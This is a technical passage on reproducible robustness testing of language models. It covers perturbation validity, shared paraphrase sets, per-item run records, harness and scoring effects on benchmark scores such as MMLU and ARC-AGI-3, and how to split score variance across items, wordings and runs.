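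For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues asked only the narrower question of whether each variant kept the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. A judge model checked 100 variants for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and three people labelled 35 for each of the riskiest edits. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of cases. The difference in questions probably accounts for much of the gap between this figure and Tran's 67%. Adding an emotional appeal may slightly change what a prompt means, but the correct answer can stay the same. The narrower question suits tests with an answer key, while tests of opinions or flattery need a broader definition of meaning.

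The label "semantically equivalent" means little without such a definition. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for five kinds of rewriting, including adding a large amount of unrelated background and adding hedging words such as "roughly". If the train question asked roughly how long the journey takes, 150 minutes would be an acceptable answer.

Checking a small sample of variants can miss enough broken ones to distort the results. If people check 35 variants and find nothing wrong, up to 8% of all variants could still be broken, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 variants, the limit is 3%. If 3% of variants had a different correct answer and the laboratory kept the old answer key, a perfect model would appear to lose 3 points, which is most of the 4-point fall that A published. With 400 items and three perturbations, A and B would do better to have people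 read all 1,200 variants.

### Why paraphrases need shared texts

Even with a fixed seed, a language model given the same instruction can word a paraphrase differently on each run, and the company that runs the model may update or withdraw it. Two laboratories that share only the instruction will therefore test different variants.

The largest paraphrase study here is by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They told GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each question five times, preserving its meaning, avoiding negations and keeping questions as questions. Another laboratory could copy this instruction exactly and get paraphrases that make the questions easier or harder. For the train question, one run might only replace "journey" with "trip", while another might ask for "the difference in minutes between 14:40 and 17:05",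 which reveals the calculation needed. Romanou and colleagues suggest that model-written paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising their language.

The choice of paraphrasing model can change which questions remain in the test. GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase 31 of the 52,966 questions, usually because they contained explicit language, and a different model might refuse others.

Lunardi and colleagues spared later users these problems by publishing all their paraphrases and the models' answers. A laboratory that shares a set should do the same and add a checksum, a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. The instruction and the name of the paraphrasing model are still worth publishing, because they help readers spot possible biases in the texts.

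### Scores, rankings and the type of change

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They always took a model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. They asked each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases, and on average models gave differing answers to between 15% and 30% of questions. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored worse on the paraphrases, five stayed about the same and one improved.

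The ranking of the models changed much less. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. τ was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped.

A laboratory's own rankings may not be as stable. The 34 models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and a fall of a few points cannot reorder models that are so far apart. Stability also depends on the type of change. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), shuffling the answer options reduced τ to 0.564 for 11 models, meaning that 12 of the 55 pairs swapped order.

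The evidence that Lunardi and colleagues' paraphrases preserved meaning is also weak. They report that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew, and they treat this pattern as a sign of quality. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would produce the same pattern. The researchers plan to add manual checks.

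The more recent *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separates changes of vocabulary from changes of grammar. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each test in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The researchers then ran 23 models on the original and both rewritten versions of three benchmarks.

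| Benchmark | Mean fall, synonyms | Mean fall, grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A large fall in scores did not imply a large change in ranking. Synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU, but only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places, because most models' scores fell by similar amounts. Grammar changes on SQuAD lowered scores much less but caused about 16 pairs to swap places.

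Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But their own example suggests that part of the MMLU result may come from synonyms replacing technical terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Even a student who knew the theory might hesitate. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but they describe no human check that it did. On SQuAD, they required it to leave the answer text in the passage unchanged, and the two kinds of rewording had much more similar effects.

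The grammar changes may also have been milder. The researchers made them only in sentences that met certain conditions, and never in subordinate clauses. Reporting "paraphrases" as a single category would hide these differences, so a shared set should list synonym changes and grammar changes separately.

### Public sets and private variants

If the texts are published, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. The models would then do well on the shared set without coping any better with new wordings. Nalbandyan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the public datasets behind SCORE.

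Lunardi and colleagues think training on the original questions may already have affected their results. On older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data, more models tended to do worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. They present this explanation as a conjecture because the correlation, based on only six benchmarks, was −0.33 and not statistically significant. If they are right, some of the drop in scores that laboratories attribute to rewording occurs because models have memorised the original questions.

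A fixed set also covers only the changes its designers thought of. HELM's keyboard rule has no obvious equivalent for Chinese characters, so the suite has a separate rule that swaps Chinese characters or words with similar pronunciations. A laboratory using only the English rule would miss these errors. Lunardi and colleagues accept that automatic paraphrases may miss some of the ways people write, and they plan to include wordings from users. Other laboratories could compare their sets with real prompts and add the missing kinds of change to the next version.

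A common compromise is to combine a public core of perturbations, which every laboratory runs, with variants that are private or change regularly. The private variants can help detect training on the core. Suppose the score of a model released before the core was published falls 4 points on the core and 5 on the private variants. A newer model's score falls 1 point on the core and 5 on the private variants. The gap has grown from 1 point to 4, which suggests that the newer model has learned the core rather than become robust in general.

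However, laboratories can't compare their private results directly. B's three falls in accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points. If perturbations generally vary that much, and A and B each draw ten private ones from the same population, the difference between their mean falls has a standard error of 2.2 points from the draw alone, even if they test the same model. Rotation causes the same problem from year to year. A laboratory can estimate the change in difficulty by running one model on both the old and new variants, but this takes extra runs and works only while that model is available. Comparisons between laboratories should therefore use the core for the main figure and the private variants as a check.

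Deterministic perturbations take less work to rotate. A and B can publish the rules in advance, agree on a secret seed, and reveal it after testing so that anyone can regenerate the exact variants. If A's company also develops the model, B or an outside body should choose the seed and keep it secret until training is over. A developer could still train on thousands of typos of the same kind, but the model might then handle typos better, which is what users want. Paraphrases take more work to rotate because each new batch needs new texts and another round of human checks.

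## Recording every step from test question to score

Two laboratories could apply identical perturbations and still publish different scores. After the perturbation, the harness adds instructions and examples to the question, sends everything to the model with certain settings, extracts the answer from the reply, and grades it. Any of these steps can raise or lower the score. If both laboratories record them, they can trace a disagreement to its cause.

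### The path in order

| Step | What to record | How an unrecorded choice can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Item | dataset version, item number, correct answer | A later version corrects the answer key, so the same reply goes from wrong to right |
| Perturbation | name, version, seed | Two laboratories' "typos" damage different words |
| Instruction template | full text around the question | "Answer in minutes" discourages "2 hours 25 minutes" |
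| Solved examples | texts and order | Examples that end in a bare number lead the model to answer with one |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) | full text, or "none sent" | "Be brief" stops the model from writing out its working |
| Chat formatting | the template that marks who is speaking | Without the marker that opens its turn, the model may continue the question instead of answering it |
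| Earlier turns | every earlier message | The model repeats a mistake from an earlier answer |
| Model | exact version, numerical precision, date and time | The company updates the model between two runs |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | reasoning effort, temperature, length limit | A short limit cuts off the reply before the answer |
| Tools and context management | tools offered, and what the harness drops or summarises in long conversations | A calculator prevents slips in arithmetic |
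| Answer extraction | the code that finds the answer in the reply | The code takes the 2 from "2 hours 25 minutes, or 145 minutes" |
| Scoring rule | the code that marks the extracted answer | One rule accepts "2h25" as equal to 145 minutes and another rejects it |

Some of these choices have large effects. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on five alignment-related benchmarks while varying the template, the number of solved examples, the sampling settings and the scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, changing these choices alone produced all six possible rankings of the three models, though one ranking appeared only at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changing only the scoring method moved one model's score by up to 46.8 points. Storing the models' parameters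 in 4 bits instead of 16 usually mattered less, changing scores by a median of 1.7 points and a maximum of 20.7. All three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

To catch errors that a list of settings would miss, a laboratory has to save the exact input that reached the model, after all cutting and formatting. For example, an early version of Li and colleagues' harness limited prompts to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut any excess from the end. When the solved examples made a prompt too long, the harness removed the test question. A list of settings would still have shown five examples and a question.

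Differences in the steps between question and score do not always matter. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One has no system prompt and a default temperature of 1.0, while another has a system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant and a temperature of 0.5. Even so, the scores developers reported matched those from independent runs.

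### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, though both reported the scores as MMLU results. The leaderboard belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran the same models through three implementations of the test: the original code, Stanford's HELM, and the version of lm-evaluation-harness behind the leaderboard.

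| Model | Original | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under the leaderboard's implementation and third under the other two. The leaderboard's version lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones such as GPT-NeoX-20B, so no fixed correction could convert one implementation's scores into another's.

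The prompts differed only slightly. HELM and lm-evaluation-harness both put "Question:" before each question, but lm-evaluation-harness also added "Choices:" and left out a line naming the subject. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the correct letter to be the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary, so a model that would have written some other word got no credit. The leaderboard's version compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones unless the code corrects for length.

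Scoring full answers probably caused most of the gap, since the original code and HELM used different prompts but gave almost the same scores. But Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so we can't confirm this from its results.

Contributors later changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. "MMLU, lm-evaluation-harness" therefore refers to two different measurements, depending on the date. Hugging Face published the exact code revisions it had compared, so readers can tell them apart. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) went further by publishing every raw prompt and prediction along with the scores.

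Similar gaps remain in newer software. Li and colleagues ran one model through later releases of lm-evaluation-harness and HELM and through Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, using the same nominal settings. The scores spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each package drew its own 300 items, but scores from two such samples would typically differ by only about 4 points. Most of the gap must come from the packages, which also differ in what they score. Li and colleagues do not break the gap down further.

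### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A more recent case involves context management, which determines what a model can still see late in a long task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It tests capability without perturbations, so these scores show how much the steps between question and score can affect a result, but not how robust a model is.

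The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

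| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". Raising effort from "low" to "max" adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than 1 point on the Provider Adapter. The effect of effort therefore depends on the harness, and readers cannot interpret a laboratory's result unless it reports both.

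Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that it had also published the faulty comparison.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown that context management affects GPT-5.6 Sol as well. OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match how people use its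 products, though as the models' developer it also benefits from the higher scores.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the test, as does the choice between identical and tuned prompts. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels each with its harness. Laboratories that test robustness over long conversations need the same labels, because a model cannot stay consistent with an earlier answer if the harness has deleted it.

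### Sensitive models or rigid scoring

If a harness marks correct replies wrong because of their phrasing, a new prompt can lower the score without making the model less accurate. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity other researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and always took the model's most probable next token.

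One paper compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options on multiple-choice tests, and matched text by fixed rules on two of the other tests. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and determined whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge's science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

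Conventional scoring could go wrong with one template, which tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will rarely begin with the option itself, so the harness may be comparing the probabilities of replies the model would almost never give.

The paper also gives a range of 17 points for Gemma-2's twelve judged scores. Twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, but elsewhere the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with either of two judges, so the range is probably wrong.

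The argument is weaker for hard tests and for individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had three people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Even with people marking, then, 27% of questions switched between right and wrong at least once, though Hua and colleagues take the result as evidence that templates hardly matter. Rigid scoring seems to explain much of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers do change.

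Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison also changed two things at once. The conventional scoring used no written reply, while the judge marked written replies and applied a more flexible rule. A laboratory can separate these effects by marking the same saved replies twice, once with the rigid rule and once with a flexible rule or human markers.

Suppose B applies A's rule to the replies it has already saved. Accuracy rises from 82% to 83% on the original items and from 76% to 82% on the new layout. The fall shrinks from 6 points to 1, so B's own rule had caused 5 of the 6 points. If the fall had stayed at 6 points and human markers had agreed with the verdicts, the cause would be a change in the model's answers. Probability scoring leaves no reply to mark again, so a laboratory that uses it has to request a written answer to each prompt and check whether that answer changes when the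 most probable option does.

Laboratories can often fix rigid scoring without a judge. Hua and colleagues scored MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with rules that recognised equivalent expressions. The correlation between rankings was 0.96 whether the rules or a judge scored the answers.

A judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its instructions, an objection *JudgeSense* (2026) raises to Hua and colleagues' work. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent sets of instructions produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that small wording changes could shift results by 1 to 5 points, while changing one judge's temperature shifted them by at most 0.6. Hua and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and agreed closely with people on most of the benchmarks. A and B's flattery test has no correct answer, so its record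 should describe the judge's prompt, version and settings as fully as those of the tested model.

### A record for one variant

B could keep the following record for the train question in its new layout. The record identifies each text by its hash, a code like the checksum of a shared perturbation set, often computed with SHA-256. The hashes here are fictional and shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
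| Item | number 17, dataset version 1.2, correct answer 145 |
| Perturbation | new layout, version 1.0, seed 0 |
| Instruction template | "Answer the question." |
| Solved examples | items 401 to 405, in that order |
| System prompt | none sent; any added by the provider unknown |
| Chat formatting | applied by the provider; template unknown |
| Earlier turns | none |
| Model | example-model-2026-08-01, through the developer's API, 6 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
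| Settings | temperature 0.7, reasoning effort low, limit of 500 tokens |
| Tools and context management | no tools; nothing cut or summarised |
| Exact input sent | saved file, SHA-256 3b7e…90c4 |
| Raw output | "2 hours 25 minutes, or 145 minutes.", SHA-256 c81d…27fa |
| Answer extraction | first number in the reply, code revision 5e2a; extracted 2 |
| Scoring rule | correct if equal to 145, code revision 5e2a; score 0 |

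The last three rows show that the model answered correctly and the extraction code failed, which readers couldn't tell from B's published score of 76%.

### Replaying the record

Laboratory A can check Laboratory B's record in stages, starting with those that don't require running the model. It first rebuilds the input from the recorded item, perturbation, template and examples, and compares the input's hash with B's. If the hashes differ, comparing the two texts shows the difference, which may be as small as the extra space that HELM put into its MMLU prompts. A program can do this for all 1,200 variants in seconds.

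Laboratory A then runs laboratory B's extraction and scoring code on the saved outputs. Both steps are deterministic, so every score should match. A can also apply its own scoring rule to the same outputs, which shows how much of the gap between the laboratories comes from scoring.

A waits until then to send the inputs to the model. The new replies may be worded differently from the old ones, so A compares average scores. In the running example, the score on one run of 400 items varies by about 1.1 points due to chance, and the difference between two runs varies by about 1.6 points. If B got 76% and A gets 74%, chance can explain the difference. If A gets 68% with identical inputs and scoring code, the model or the service that hosts it has probably changed.

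### Existing formats

Laboratories can base this record on the GRID card, a summary for one model on one benchmark that Li and colleagues propose. The card lists the template, sampling settings, number of examples, scoring method, numerical precision and a hash of the model's parameters. It also gives the lowest, mean and highest scores under a named set of alternative settings, and states what the laboratory did not vary. Li and colleagues warn that a developer could still choose alternative settings that make its model look stable.

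Inspect automatically logs each run, including every item's input, output, target answer and score, according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*. The log also records the code revision and details of the dataset and scorer, according to *Log Viewer*, also from UK AISI. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect keeps the earlier version of a score if someone later corrects it, and records who changed a setting during a run and when. B could use this edit history to correct its extraction error openly.

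*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format of the same name for results from different harnesses, along with a public collection of results. The format has sections for the source of a result, the model, the generation settings and the meaning of the scores, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A converter accepts results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. Contributors may leave fields blank, which brings in more results, but two valid records may then lack the details needed to compare them. Version 0.2.2 assumes a single model, and support for systems of several models is planned for later, according to comments in the *Review summary* of the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the format.

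ISED, a Canadian government department, gives reporting advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* but does not specify a file format. It asks evaluators to report the model version, temperature, system and user prompts, and the prompt and version of any judge model. It also asks how extensively people checked automatic scores and whether the evaluator has ties to the developer.

| Format | Unit it covers | Exact inputs and outputs | Scores under other settings |
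|---|---|---|---|
| GRID card | one model on one benchmark | no | yes |
| Inspect log | one run, item by item | yes | only by comparing logs |
| Every Eval Ever | one result | optional | only by comparing records |
| ISED Canada's advice | a whole report | prompts, where safe to publish | not requested |

For A and B, Inspect logs come closest to the record described above. A and B could convert the logs to the Every Eval Ever format to exchange results, and add a GRID card for readers who want to know how much the score depends on the settings.

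### What a laboratory cannot record or publish

When a laboratory tests a model through an API, the interface to a model on a company's servers, it knows what it sent but not everything the model received. The company may add a system prompt, filter the request or route it to a different model. Li and colleagues list system prompts, moderation, routing, API version and region among the factors their experiments did not cover. The Provider Adapter harness has a similar limit, since ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the harness passes back to Astra. The hash of an input covers only the part the laboratory can see, so the record should mark the rest as unknown.

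A company can also update a model without changing its name. Requesting a dated version reduces this risk, and a laboratory that runs an open-weight model itself can remove it by recording a hash of the parameters. Otherwise, a laboratory can check for changes by running a fixed set of unperturbed prompts before and after each test. With 400 items, the score would have to change by about 3 points to stand out from chance if the set is run once each time, or about 1.4 points if it is run five times.

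Individual answers can reveal smaller changes. Suppose A selects the items on which the model gave the same result in all five earlier runs. About 5 of the 80 unstable items will be among them by chance, and two or three of those will flip on the next run. Twenty flips would be strong evidence of an update, even if the average score stayed the same. A still could not tell whether the company had changed the model, its system prompt or the routing.

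Laboratories may also have good reasons to keep test items secret. ISED Canada advises evaluators to withhold dangerous content and methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and to hold back part of any test set so that developers cannot train on it. It suggests describing how the laboratory built the data and giving synthetic examples where possible. It also distinguishes between the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as governments, which may receive more information.

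A laboratory can also use hashes to prove that it did not change a private item, by publishing the item's hash before testing and revealing the text later. Someone who guessed the text could confirm the guess by computing its hash, so the laboratory should add a long secret random string to each item before hashing it. Until the laboratory reveals the items, others can run the full replay test only if they have received the items in confidence.

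## Reporting the mean and the variance

Laboratories A and B could confirm every score in each other's records and still publish different figures for "the variance", because the term can refer to any of four quantities. In the table, "wording" means any variant of the prompt, including one with typos or a new layout.

| Source of variance | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | some questions are harder than others | the model always solves item 1 and never solves item 2 |
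| Wordings | some wordings lower accuracy across the whole test | accuracy is 80% with one layout and 76% with another |
| Items reacting differently to wordings | one wording helps some items and hurts others | a paraphrase leads to a right answer on item 3 and a wrong one on item 4 |
| Repeated runs | the same prompt gets different answers | the model solves item 5 on one run and fails it on the next |

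When a wording affects one item differently from others, statisticians call this an interaction. If a laboratory reports only "variance 0.05", readers have to guess which of the four variances it measured.

### Splitting the variance of single answers

Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench to separate the difficulty of items from the effect of prompts. Their method starts with a grid that has a row for each item, a column for each variant, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Let Y be the score in a cell, m the mean of the whole grid, and mᵢ the mean of row i. Each score's distance from the overall mean is the sum of two distances:

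Y − m = (mᵢ − m) + (Y − mᵢ)

To get the variance, square both sides and average over all the cells. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(mᵢ − m)(Y − mᵢ), but it averages to zero because the distances from a row's mean add up to zero within that row. This leaves:

total variance = average of (mᵢ − m)² + average of (Y − mᵢ)²

The item part, (mᵢ − m)², measures how much the rows differ from each other. The prompt part, (Y − mᵢ)², measures how much the answers change within a row. The brittleness share is the prompt part divided by the total. Here is the calculation for four items and four variants:

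| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Row mean | Item part | Prompt part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.25, and the brittleness share is 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%.

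The prompt part combines the effect of wordings on the whole test with the interaction between wordings and items. The variance of the column means, 0.031, is due to wordings, and the other 0.063 is interaction. If the model had solved item 3 only under variant 4 instead of only under variant 1, every column mean would be 0.50 and the range would fall from 50 points to zero, but the brittleness share would still be 37.5%. A laboratory should therefore report the two components separately.

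The share also depends on the items. If the test had four more items that the model always got right, the share would fall to 25%, although the model would be no more robust. The number of variants matters too. With P variants drawn at random, the average variance within a row is (P − 1)/P of its long-run value, which is 75% for 4 variants and 94% for 16. Laboratories can correct for this by dividing by P − 1 instead of P when they calculate each row's variance. They should compare brittleness shares only if they used the same items and perturbation set.

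### When chance looks like brittleness

Suppose the model gets an item right half the time whatever the wording. If the laboratory runs each of four variants once, it might record 1, 0, 1, 0. Another item might be right every time under variants 1 and 3 and wrong every time under variants 2 and 4, which would give the same record. With ten runs of each variant, the two items look very different:

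| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 5 of 10 right | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Wording only | 10 of 10 right | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A laboratory can estimate the average effect of chance over a whole test with two runs instead of ten. If a model has a chance p of answering a prompt correctly, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the run variance. For A and B's model, two runs of the same prompts disagree on about 40 of the 400 items, or 10%, so the average run variance is about 0.05. The laboratory can subtract this variance from the prompt part of a single-run grid to estimate how much of that part is due to wording.

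Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once and acknowledge that they can't fully separate chance from wording, so the variance they attribute to the prompt is an upper bound. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at zero temperature, but this setting doesn't always remove chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to 9 points at zero temperature.

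### Brittlebench's results

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They used 15 perturbations in four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and merged or split words
- padding, which adds quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt
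- added context, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases that change the vocabulary, the grammar or anything the paraphrasing model chooses

The table gives results from the October 2026 revision for prompts without solved examples. The researchers averaged accuracy over the six benchmarks for each perturbation, then reported the largest drop in each group of perturbations.

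| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

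The zeros mean that no paraphrase lowered the model's score. For these models, it matters that the researchers' ranges include the original prompt. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.7% on the original prompts and between 66.6% and 67.0% on the three paraphrases. Its range of 2.37 points is the gap between the original and the best paraphrase, and the paraphrases are within half a point of each other.

The revision's headline claim that accuracy can fall by about 21% comes from the largest figure, 21.6 points. That drop was for one model and one perturbation, quotation marks around the prompt. The other two kinds of padding lowered the same model's score by 3.6 and 3.3 points, so its mean drop from padding was 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the largest drop is wide, from 15.1 to 28.5 points, because the researchers resampled only six benchmarks to calculate it. The headline claim also leaves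 out prompts with solved examples, for which the largest drop was 27.3 points, on Qwen3-8B.

The March 2026 version gave a headline figure of about 12%. The figure increased because both the scores and the way they were summarized changed. In March, quotation marks lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.6 points. Accuracy on the original prompts also changed between versions, rising from 54.8% to 81.5% for Qwen3-32B, but the commercial models' figures stayed the same, so the researchers probably changed how they prompted or scored the open-weight models.

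Scoring may also explain part of the 21.6-point drop. With solved examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, below the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing on questions with four or five options. A score that low suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring code could recognise.

One perturbation changed the ranking of the open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this counts any change, even a swap between two neighbours. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings better shows how far models moved. Without solved examples, it averaged 0.91 when the perturbation added spaces around punctuation and 0.63 when it added blank lines. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94, and dropping the top model to fourth place gives 0.66.

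Perturbations accounted for about half the variance in correctness for most open-weight models, and for more than about 25% for the two commercial ones. These shares pool all six benchmarks and all the perturbations. The share was above one half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty was the larger source of variance on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA and now differ mainly in robustness. But guessing could also produce a high share. If a model guessed independently on the original and 15 variants of each question, its share would be about 94%, and GPQA's questions are hard enough that weaker models probably guess often. The researchers also warn that harsher perturbations would automatically raise the share.

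Some smaller experiments tested how far these results extend:

- **Combined perturbations.** Applying two perturbations to Qwen3-8B on MMLU lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the two affected the result.
- **Written reasoning.** Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average drop under three word-level perturbations from 2.79 to 2.38 points.
- **Code.** On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the damaged words into their programs, which then failed to run.
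- **Mathematics.** On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 44.6 points, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 11.8.

### From single answers to the mean

A brittleness share of 50% doesn't mean that wording causes half the uncertainty in a model's average accuracy. Averaging reduces each source of variance by a different amount. If a laboratory tests I items under P wordings with R runs of each prompt, and draws the items and wordings at random, the variance of the mean is:

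variance of the mean = s_I/I + s_P/P + s_IP/(IP) + s_e/(IPR)

Here s_I is the variance over items, s_P is the variance over wordings, s_IP is the interaction variance, and s_e is the run variance. The standard error is the square root of the result. A term shrinks only when the laboratory increases a number in that term's denominator, so extra runs reduce only the last term.

Take a model with 60% accuracy and variances of 0.14 for items, 0.0004 for wordings, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.05 for runs. A wording variance of 0.0004 means that the accuracies under different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 points. The formula gives these standard errors:

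| Items | Wordings | Runs | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
| 1,250 | 4 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 50,000 | 1.8 points |

Adding nine wordings lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 1.8 points, while running a single wording ten times lowers it only to 2.8. Each new wording also involves a new run, so it averages out chance as well as differences between wordings. Once the laboratory has ten wordings, running each one ten times makes almost no difference, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 items.

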